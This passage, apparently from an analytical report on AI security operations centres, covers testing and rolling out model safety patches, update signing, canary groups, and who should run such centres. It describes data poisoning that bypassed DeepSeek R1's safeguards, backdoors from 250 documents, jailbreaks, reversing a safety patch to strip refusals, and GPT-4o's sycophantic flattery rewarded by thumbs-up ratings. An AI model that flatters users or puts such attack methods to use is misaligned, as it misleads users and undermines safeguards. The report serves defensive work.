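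In a second comparison, between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Cacioli tried the usual shortcut of asking each question once with randomness switched off. This missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives the number of changed questions for this pair as 426 in one place and 591 in another. A centre should therefore run each important case several times. Three runs per question were enough for fairly reliable scores in Cacioli's test.

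It would help to know in advance which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, but none worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight. Doing this with a security patch would also be dangerous, because an attacker could write requests that look risky to reach the unpatched model.

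The effect of an update also depends on the instructions that surround the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade search results using the same sets of instructions. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. The airline therefore can't tell from a developer's test how a new model will behave with the airline's own instructions.

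This matters for the tests themselves, because many teams use a language model to grade the answers. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini Flash Lite and found that the newer one graded better overall but wrongly graded 5.7% of the answers that the older one had graded correctly. A centre should keep the same grader while it compares two versions of an assistant, because otherwise a change in the results may come from the grader.

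### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update went through the same kinds of test that a security patch would, though it wasn't one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed them.

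The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed such a combined effect.

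Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

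OpenAI had good measurements but vague doubts from its testers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them. If a model learns to please people too much, the fault will look like an improvement in a test that measures whether people are pleased.

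OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left little time for problems to appear before everyone had the new version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By the weekend, users were posting examples of the model's inappropriate praise online, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports. OpenAI was also monitoring early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

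OpenAI used two kinds of patch. Late on Sunday, it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

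OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its general release. It also planned to announce even small updates and list their known limitations, because it hadn't announced this update in advance.

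The new sycophancy tests should catch the same failure if it happens again. Volunteers and expert testers are more likely to catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure, but only if their doubts can affect the release decision. The airline could require a named manager to investigate every tester's objection before release, even if the new version has passed all the other tests.

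## How can one tested fix reach many separate deployments safely?

Suppose the developer of the airline's model builds a patch against the refund attack and tests it on the original model. The fleet has 10,000 deployments at travel companies, and most of those companies have changed something, so the developer has tested a version that few customers actually run. Each kind of local change can make the patch useless or harmful:

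| Local change | How the patch can fail | How the patch can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Extra training has shifted the activations the patch acts on | It undoes part of what the customer trained |
| Compression | Rounding distorts small changes to the weights | The compressed copy refuses too much or too little |
| Local instructions | An instruction to approve all refunds under €50 conflicts with the patch | A refusal in plain words crashes a program that expects structured data |
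| Tools | The attack works through a voucher tool that nobody tested | A new rule blocks a legitimate payment tool |
| Hardware | A small device lacks the memory to run the new classifier | Answers arrive too late |

### Fine-tuned copies

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, applied a single safety patch to many public fine-tuned models. They built it from the original model by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v*. The patch then changes selected tables of weights, *W*, by

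ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The patch strengthens the part of each table's output that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. The increase is a fraction λ, which was 20% for the small models. An operator can load the patch as a small file and remove it without retraining.

On eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points out of 100. An overall score, which also covers cyber misuse, excessive refusals and general ability, rose by 2.3 points. But the overall score fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three of the eight variants, including one tuned for programming. On four variants of a much larger 27-billion-parameter model, safety improved by 5.6 points but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6, so the overall score fell slightly.

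Han and Takahashi measured how far each variant's internal refusal direction had drifted from the original's, but this didn't predict which variants the patch would harm. One variant that had drifted a long way gained 6.5 points, and another that had barely drifted gained 0.1. Small differences are uncertain because three AI judges scored the answers and agreed unanimously on only 22% of them. When Han and Takahashi rebuilt the patch with different harmless prompts, one of the three losses became a gain of 0.5 points, so a centre could try rebuilding a patch that makes a variant worse.

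Deployments can also need different patch strengths. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied services where the provider fine-tunes a model on data each customer uploads. They applied an older patching method at equal strength to two customers' models, one trained on harmful examples and the other on summarising conversations. No shared strength suited both. As they increased it, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's score for summaries fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

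Li and colleagues' method simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the patch on the damaged model at each stage, using ordinary tasks as well. The patch gave 99.7% safe answers for the first customer and left the second customer's score at 50.4%. These results are very good, but Li and colleagues left testing on adaptive attacks and borderline requests to future work, so the patched models may refuse questions they should answer.

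A centre could also adjust the patch for each variant. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter whose strength is set for each target model using a few examples. *Q-realign* (2026) reports restoring the safety behaviour of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters in under 40 minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, 500 variants would take about two weeks on one card or 17 hours on twenty. The computing is affordable, but customers would have to hand over their weights or do the work themselves.

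### Compressed copies

Compression can change a model's refusals before anyone installs a patch. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with compressed copies in which each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its compressed copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it wasn't simply safer.

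In another test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, and Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. The original model then produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the compressed copy in 24.2%. A different compression program, whose copies were about as small, changed neither model's results. Random weight changes of the same size also had little effect on average, so the specific rounding errors matter and "4-bit" does not adequately describe a variant.

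Ordinary quality tests may not reveal the damage. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points. In the worst case, quality rose by 8 points and refusals fell by 68. Kadadekar also built a quick screening test based on changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all nine cases for full safety testing and put about half of the compressed copies in a low-risk group. But the screen was calibrated on the same models, so a centre would have to check it on its own fleet.

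Both studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods, so the problem may be milder for the biggest commercial models.

Compression can also distort the patch. Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.08, and compression rounds each weight to one of sixteen evenly spaced values, about 0.011 apart. If a patch changes each weight by 0.001 before compression, only about 9% of the stored values will change, each by about 0.011. The average change may be right, but the compressed copy has a cruder patch than the one the developer tested.

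There is less evidence on hardware. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults and numerical noise among the ordinary disturbances that may weaken safety behaviour. Smith and Ingram point out that models in cars and other devices run on different hardware from the machines that trained them. A final test should therefore run on the same kind of device the customer uses.

### An inventory of the fleet

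The centre needs to know which variants exist before it can choose which ones to test. A model registry is a database of deployments. For each one, it should record the weights' fingerprint, the parent model, the compression program and its settings, the versions of the instructions and classifiers, the tools and their permissions, the hardware, a contact person and the last check-in date.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into one release, such as the parent model, training datasets and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for such lists in ordinary software, can also describe models and datasets. If someone discovers a poisoned dataset, the centre can use the bills of materials to find every release trained on it, then use the registry to find the customers who run those releases.

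Any such inventory will have gaps, because customers may not report every copy they compress. For published weights, the centre can find only the copies that people upload and label. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 public models tagged as derivatives of four small base models. They also found that the model creators' descriptions were a poor guide to how safely the models behaved.

Even with a complete inventory, the centre can't test a fix on every configuration. Four sets of weights, three levels of compression, five sets of instructions, four sets of tools and three kinds of hardware make 720 combinations. At 3,000 trials each and ten seconds per trial, the 2.16 million trials would take one machine 6,000 hours, which a large developer could probably afford. Building 720 realistic test environments, with customers' private documents and tools, would be much harder.

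Software testers often take a shortcut and cover every pair of settings at least once. Here each of the five instruction sets must be tested with each of the four tool sets, so the centre needs at least 20 configurations and probably not many more. NIST's research on ordinary software found that one setting or a pair of settings triggered most failures. Whether this is also true of language models is unclear, so the centre should also test the most widely used combinations and those where a mistake would do the most damage, such as assistants that can issue large refunds.

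### One update from start to finish

With the test configurations chosen, an update could go through these steps:

1. **Build.** The developer prepares the patch, with separate versions for variants that need them, such as 4-bit copies.
2. **Central validation.** The centre runs the tests for a single model on the original and on the chosen configurations.
3. **Signature.** The people who hold the signing keys approve the exact files that passed.
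4. **Canary group.** A few hundred deployments, covering every important variant, install the patch first.
5. **Local acceptance test.** Each customer, including those in the canary group, replays perhaps 200 of its own recorded requests with the payment tools disconnected. If too many fail, the customer declines the patch and sends the centre a count of the failures.
6. **Widening.** The centre releases the patch to 5% of the fleet, then 25%, then everyone, with a pause after each stage.
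7. **Monitoring.** The centre compares refusals, tool errors and complaints with those of deployments still on the old version during the same hours, because a snowstorm would raise the numbers for both.
8. **Rollback.** If the patch exceeds a limit set beforehand, deployments return to the previous version.

Rolling back the patch also brings back the weakness, so the travel companies should revoke the refund permission first and restore it once they have a working replacement patch.

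Local acceptance tests matter most for the deployments the centre knows least about. In the search-grading experiments described earlier, the same model update improved results under one set of instructions and worsened them under another. Only the customer can run the test with its real instructions and documents, and it can do so without showing them to anyone.

### Signatures that survive a stolen key

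If deployments install whatever the centre sends, an attacker who takes over the update system controls all of them. When updates are signed with a single key, the attacker only needs to steal that key. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design that limits this damage by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

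The *root* role lists which keys belong to the other roles. Its keys stay offline, and several holders have to sign together. If a change needs signatures from three of five keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets three is about 1 in 100,000. The *targets* role signs a list of approved files with their fingerprints and sizes. The *snapshot* role signs the version numbers of the lists that belong together. The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the current snapshot. This signing is automated, so the timestamp key has to be online, but a thief who steals only that key can't approve a malicious file.

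An attacker may not need a forged file, because genuine old files can also do harm. The Update Framework's *Security* describes three attacks of this kind, which would look like this in an AI fleet:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result for the airline | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Sends an old file with a genuine signature | It reinstalls a classifier that misses the refund attack | The update program rejects version numbers lower than those it has seen |
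| Freeze | Keeps sending the same old answer about available updates | It never hears about the patch | The timestamp expires and the program reports a problem |
| Mix-and-match | Combines genuine files from different releases | It runs new weights with a probe made for the old ones | The snapshot shows which versions belong together |

The centre also has to follow the rollback rule. To undo a faulty patch, the centre has to publish a new list with a higher version number that points to the old files, because it can't resend last week's list.

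TUF can't stop an attacker from blocking updates, but it lets the deployment detect that updates have stopped. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, which provides free signing tools, calls the regular timestamp "by far the most controversial part" of TUF because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. TUF also has to be implemented correctly. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a version whose faulty rollback checks meant an attacker could force clients to install older software.

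Uptane extends TUF to cars, which have a problem much like an AI fleet's. One car may contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and the brakes need a different update from the radio. Uptane therefore uses two repositories. The *image repository* holds all approved software, signed mostly with offline keys. The *director repository* keeps an inventory of each car and specifies which files to install on each computer. The car's main computer accepts an update only if the two repositories' records of the file match.

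For AI models, the director would use the model registry to send one patch to full-precision copies and another to 4-bit copies. An attacker who took over only the director couldn't introduce a new file but could still send a deployment the wrong approved file. Approved files should list the variants they are for, so that deployments can check for themselves.

Current practice with models is simpler. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool that fingerprints every file in a model and signs the whole list. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way. But a signature doesn't show whether a newer version exists, so signing alone doesn't prevent a freeze attack.

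Old model files can also bring old weaknesses back. Smith and Ingram note that TensorFlow, like Keras, still uses vulnerable functions for some older models. A customer with the latest signed software may therefore still be at risk.

### How large should the canary group be?

A signature doesn't show that a patch works, so the centre still needs the canary group. By the same arithmetic as for test trials, a random group of *n* deployments misses a fault that affects a share *s* of the fleet with probability (1 − s)ⁿ:

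| Share of the fleet affected | Missed by 100 | Missed by 200 | Missed by 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 5% |

A random group of 100 deployments would probably miss a fault confined to a variant that makes up 0.5% of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, that variant has 50 deployments, and they might all be at hospitals. The centre can do better by choosing five deployments of each important variant. With 40 such variants, the group needs only 200 deployments, and it is certain to include a faulty one if the fault affects every copy of any of these variants. If the fault affects half the copies of one variant, the chance that none of the five chosen has it is about 3%.

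The fault also has to appear while someone is monitoring the deployment. Suppose the patch causes one serious error in 1,000 conversations and each deployment has 200 conversations a day. Five deployments then have 1,000 conversations a day in total, and the chance of no serious error is 37% over the first day and 5% over the first three days.

Those three days also give attackers time to compromise unpatched deployments. Suppose they compromise 1% a day, and the patch has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would disable the whole fleet but that the canary group would reveal. Releasing the patch to everyone immediately would disable 200 deployments on average, while each day of waiting would let attackers compromise about 100. If a disabled assistant is as bad as a compromised one, waiting is worthwhile for up to two days, or only about ten hours if attackers compromise 5% a day. In general,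 the centre should wait less than *q/a* days, where *q* is the chance of such a fault and *a* is the daily rate of compromise.

Nobody will know *a* or *q* precisely during an attack, but rough figures are better than applying the same timetable to every patch.

A temporary protection reduces the harm from waiting. If the travel companies require human approval for refunds to new accounts, *a* falls sharply and the centre has time for a longer canary stage. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an American industry group, gave similar advice for ordinary systems in November 2026, according to Business News This Week. The group recommended testing changes before a wider rollout and using temporary protections while permanent fixes are being prepared.

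The patch may also help attackers. Someone who gets a copy during the canary stage can compare it with the old version, work out which weakness it fixes and attack deployments that haven't received it yet. The centre should therefore widen the rollout faster once outsiders have the patch.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages in history with an update meant to protect its customers. Its Falcon program runs inside the core of the operating system and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike updates the program itself only occasionally, but sends out small files with new detection rules much more often.

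CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule that the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse Windows' channels for communication between programs. The definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule used in the tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the program never had to read the missing input. The first several rules that customers received also had the wildcard and worked normally.

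On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one required a specific value in the 21st field. The company's validator, which checked new rules before release, compared them with the definition and found the expected 21 fields. On customers' machines, Falcon had no 21st value to read, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Because Falcon loads early when a computer starts, many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

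CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

A canary group would very probably have stopped this. The fault crashed almost every Windows machine that had a recent version of Falcon and received the file, so even ten test machines should have been enough to reveal it. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, starting with its own computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But the rule files, which could crash a machine just as badly, went straight from the validator to customers.

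AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A new line in the system instructions or a different classifier threshold looks like a setting, so staff may send it to every deployment without the tests they would require for new weights. A misplaced decimal point in a threshold could block every request at every travel company.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and added a check that prevents Falcon from reading past the end of its data. It now tests each field with specific values as well as wildcards, and tests every new rule before release. New rules go to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, with time to gather data at each stage. Customers can choose where and when to install them. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code and began an independent review of its release process.

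The outage also shows that a rollback can fail if the update breaks the part that receives the rollback. A deployment should keep its update program separate from the model and its classifiers, and store the last working version locally. An airline whose assistant refuses every request can then restore that version without help from the centre.

### Approving changes in advance

Giving customers control makes a CrowdStrike-style outage less likely but delays good patches. If a hospital's safety committee meets once a month, a patch that takes two days to build may wait another four weeks. The committee could instead decide in advance which changes it will accept.

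The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises some changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the method. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on AI devices two years later.

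For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could state which data the maker will use, how many strokes the new version must find in a separate set of scans, and how the maker will inform hospitals. If the new version met those requirements, the maker could release it. Extending the program to look for tumours would require a new authorisation.

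A travel company could approve classifier updates on similar terms. It might accept any signed update that wrongly blocks no more than 10 of 2,000 ordinary requests, gives the assistant no new permissions, has spent 24 hours in a canary group that includes the company's variant, and can be rolled back within five minutes. Its update program could check these conditions and install the patch overnight without involving staff.

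The medical comparison only partly applies to general assistants. A stroke detector does one narrow task with right and wrong answers, so its maker can specify a meaningful accuracy limit, but a general assistant can go wrong in ways that no such limit covers. The agency's plans also suit changes that the maker can foresee, and a new attack may need a kind of patch that nobody listed. The customer still needs someone authorised to approve such an emergency change at any hour.

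### Hosted, customer-run and published models

How much of this the centre can do depends on how the model reaches its users:

| | Hosted by the developer | Run by customers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a patch spreads | Minutes to days | Days to months | Unpredictably |
| Who stays unpatched | Almost nobody, except on old versions the developer still offers | Customers who refuse, forget or are offline | Possibly most copies |
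| How a rollback works | The developer restores the old version for everyone | Each deployment restores its stored copy | Each user decides |

By default, a hosted model changes for everyone at once, which is the quickest way to deliver a bad patch as well as a good one, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The developer can create a canary group by sending 1% of requests to the new version, but this group must be chosen as carefully as any other, because a small customer with unusual instructions that sends one in 100,000 requests will make up only about the same share of the sample. The developer can also keep the old version available for a few weeks while customers run their acceptance tests, but attackers can also use it during that time.

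When customers run their own copies, a bad patch rarely reaches all of them on the same day, but some deployments stay unpatched for a long time. If 60% of the 10,000 travel companies install the patch within a week and another 25% within a month, 1,500 are still vulnerable after a month. Some may have a good reason, such as a failed acceptance test, and others may run the assistant on a ship with a poor connection. The centre needs to know why each company hasn't installed the patch, because those whose tests failed need a different patch, while those with poor connections need a reminder or a copy of the patch on a USB stick.

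A deployment could also restrict itself when it hasn't received a valid timestamp for a week, for example by switching off refunds but continuing to answer questions. This protects customers who have forgotten about updates. But an attacker could switch off refunds by blocking the connection, so automatic restriction would be a poor choice for a function that patients depend on.

The developer can't recall published weights. Hosting platforms can delete or label a dangerous file, but copies remain on private machines, and other people may already have built new models from it. Each of these new models may need its own patch, and nobody has a complete list of them.

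Operators have a strong reason to install a patch when they are the victims of the weakness, as with a prompt injection or a planted backdoor. A developer can reach many of them through signed releases, public warnings and the platforms where they download models. But a patch may not help if the weakness lets people use the model to build weapons, because the operator may be the attacker, who will keep the old version or remove the patch.

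A published patch may make a model's safeguards easier to remove. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could apply their safety patch with its sign reversed to reduce a model's refusals, so they favour a staged release with a misuse review. For dangers of this kind, the developer has to test before publishing the weights.

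## Should the centre be separate, and who should run it?

Somebody has to test the travel companies' patch, sign it and monitor the rollout. AI specialists in an ordinary security operations centre could do this, and so could a separate AI centre at a developer or large user, a centre shared across an industry, or a government centre.

| | Specialists in an ordinary centre | Separate centre in one company | Shared industry centre | Government centre |
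|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if they have authority to act | Minutes | Hours to days, because members decide whether to act | Hours to weeks |
| Access to logs | The company's own | The company's own; for a developer, also its hosted traffic | Whatever members send | Whatever companies send, plus secret intelligence |
| Expertise | Knows the business but sees few AI attacks | Knows its own models well | Sees attacks on many members | Knows foreign states but struggles to match industry pay |
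| Cost | A few salaries | Millions of dollars a year | Millions, split among members | Tens of millions or more |
| Conflicts of interest | Wants to avoid embarrassing the company | The same, plus pressure to release products | Large members may control it | May also punish companies or want to use flaws itself |
| Damage if breached | One company | One company, or a developer's whole fleet | Every member's reports | Every company's reports and state secrets |

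These are only tendencies, and a good shared centre could easily outperform a neglected in-house one.

Most of the cost of an in-house centre is night and weekend cover. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed takes about five people, allowing for holidays and training. Two desks take ten people, who cost $2 million a year at $200,000 per person. A company with an ordinary security operations centre could instead hire two AI specialists for $400,000 a year and teach the existing night staff to disconnect an AI system's tools.

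### AI specialists in an existing team

IBM uses the term "AI-SOC" for an extension of the existing security operations centre, not a new department. The centre's analysts turn attack methods from MITRE ATLAS into detection rules for the tools they already use, and data scientists join the response to incidents. *AI Security Operations* (2026), by the IT consulting firm Sayers, advises against separate AI security teams because a parallel path for alerts makes it unclear who is accountable. Both companies sell help with this kind of integration.

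The advice is still sound for most companies, because attacks on AI rarely involve only the AI. OpenAI's agents used a package server, stolen passwords and new administrator accounts, all of which an ordinary analyst would recognise. A separate AI team might have seen the strange transcripts but not the server alerts.

Putting specialists in an existing team doesn't automatically give them authority, though. Sayers describes security staff who notice a problem but can't intervene in the application, and engineers who understand the model but miss the security risk. Deciding in advance who may act, as the airline did, would solve the first problem. A separate AI desk makes sense once AI incidents are full-time work for several people, as they surely are at a frontier developer.

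A developer that runs its own centre may spend too little on it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that developers bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system, and fall behind competitors if they alone spend heavily on security. If a centre cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, it would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. But a developer that bore a tenth of the damage would save only $5 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to build the centre.

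### A new industry centre or the existing ones

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the US government doesn't need to create an AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing body, considers AI one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that phishing has no ISAC of its own. Its members already discuss AI threats in a technical committee and special interest groups, and the government can already send intelligence through existing ISACs.

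IT-ISAC has a stake in this question because a new centre might compete with it for members. Its argument is also mostly about attackers who use AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. An analyst can treat a phishing email written by AI much like any other phishing email, but investigating a poisoned model takes different skills.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want an AI-ISAC partly because of attacks of that kind. They describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Any other developer that trained on those repositories would want to know.

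A warning would help because developers are unlikely to find the planted text themselves. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If a training set contains a billion documents and the developer inspects a random million, it has a 78% chance of seeing none of the 250. If another company names the repository, the developer can find them with a simple search.

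Their AI-ISAC would bring together frontier developers, the companies that run their data centres, and agencies including the NSA and CISA. They think the government's plan focuses on essential services that use AI and leaves out the developers. They also want explicit antitrust protection for companies that share methods such as data poisoning, because existing protections may not cover that sharing.

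Part of this already exists in the Frontier Model Forum's private channel. Meserole (2026), who works for the forum, mentioned the channel in testimony. Banerjee and Aarne object that it lacks government participation and sufficient legal protection. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" to share information about new AI threats.

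IT-ISAC could host a specialist group for attacks on AI, with its own analysts and stricter rules on who sees attack samples. This would avoid the cost of a new organisation, though the group would still need the antitrust protection that Banerjee and Aarne want.

### Proposals for a government centre

Governments have secret intelligence about foreign states that no industry body can collect. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" to share it with AI companies. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes that company staff with security clearances work with intelligence analysts in secure facilities. If the analysts knew how a foreign weapons programme was trying to use AI, they could tell the developer, which could then adjust its classifiers and report suspicious prompts back.

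Hersman would start with biological weapons, because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are more developed. One obstacle is that export control law can discourage laboratories from sharing, since a laboratory that passes on a finding about weapons may break the law. The centre would give companies some legal protection, and the government couldn't use their reports to punish them.

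The fusion centre would be slow to help most engineers. Only US citizens could get clearances, and few of them would, so analysts would have to write a less classified version of each warning before it could circulate inside a company. Hersman accepts this and wants the centre to fill gaps rather than centralise everything.

Her centre would also deal mainly with people who use AI to build weapons. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar intelligence programme covering attempts to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, which is closer to the work of an AI security operations centre.

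The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The expanded centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would test models for dangerous abilities and warn the president in an emergency. It wouldn't monitor deployments, so a government centre that also did that would cost more.

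Other agencies have since taken on some of the testing. Executive Order 14409 directs the NSA and CISA to measure models' hacking abilities in classified settings and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The government recognises 16 such sectors, and CISA already manages eight of them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that designation gives companies access to incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. Companies would still do their own monitoring, so this is the least intrusive of the government proposals.

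It would also depend on an understaffed agency. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads on AI security. That seems likely, because the June order already divides the work among the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, and the Commerce Department made the year's most drastic intervention.

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Hersman's case for a new centre draws heavily on the government's intervention in an Anthropic release in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected partners working on cyber defence. In her account, the government forced Anthropic to take both down on 12 June, the two sides improvised the rules, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June after an agreement.

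Statements from both sides mostly support this account, but it needs some corrections. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, but did not order a shutdown. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and, as Anthropic understood it, the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

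On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Accounts of the trigger differ. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak concerned Fable, that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also names Fable, and reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief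 executive. The official may have used "Mythos" for both versions.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

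There is good evidence that the process was improvised. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The department regularly uses such unpublished letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

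Hersman also calls the government's conduct "seemingly punitive". The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, according to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*. That makes the suspicion understandable, but the public statements don't establish a motive.

A standing centre could have settled the factual questions sooner, since comparing Fable with weaker models should take days at most once somebody has the prompts. Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies restricting a model would have remained open. A shared severity scale might help with that question. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. Hersman's fusion centre might not have handled this case, because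 the case involved hacking and she would start with biology.

Anthropic has since agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. It has also promised to share its threat reports before publication. That gives the government a direct channel to one developer, but someone still needs to pass its warnings on to other developers and customers.

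### One target for every attacker

The main objection to a central body is that an intruder could get everyone's logs, a collection of working attacks and the keys that sign updates by breaking in once. Similar breaches have happened. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies. In 2017, hackers published a Windows hacking tool that Microsoft said came from the NSA. Weeks later, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals.

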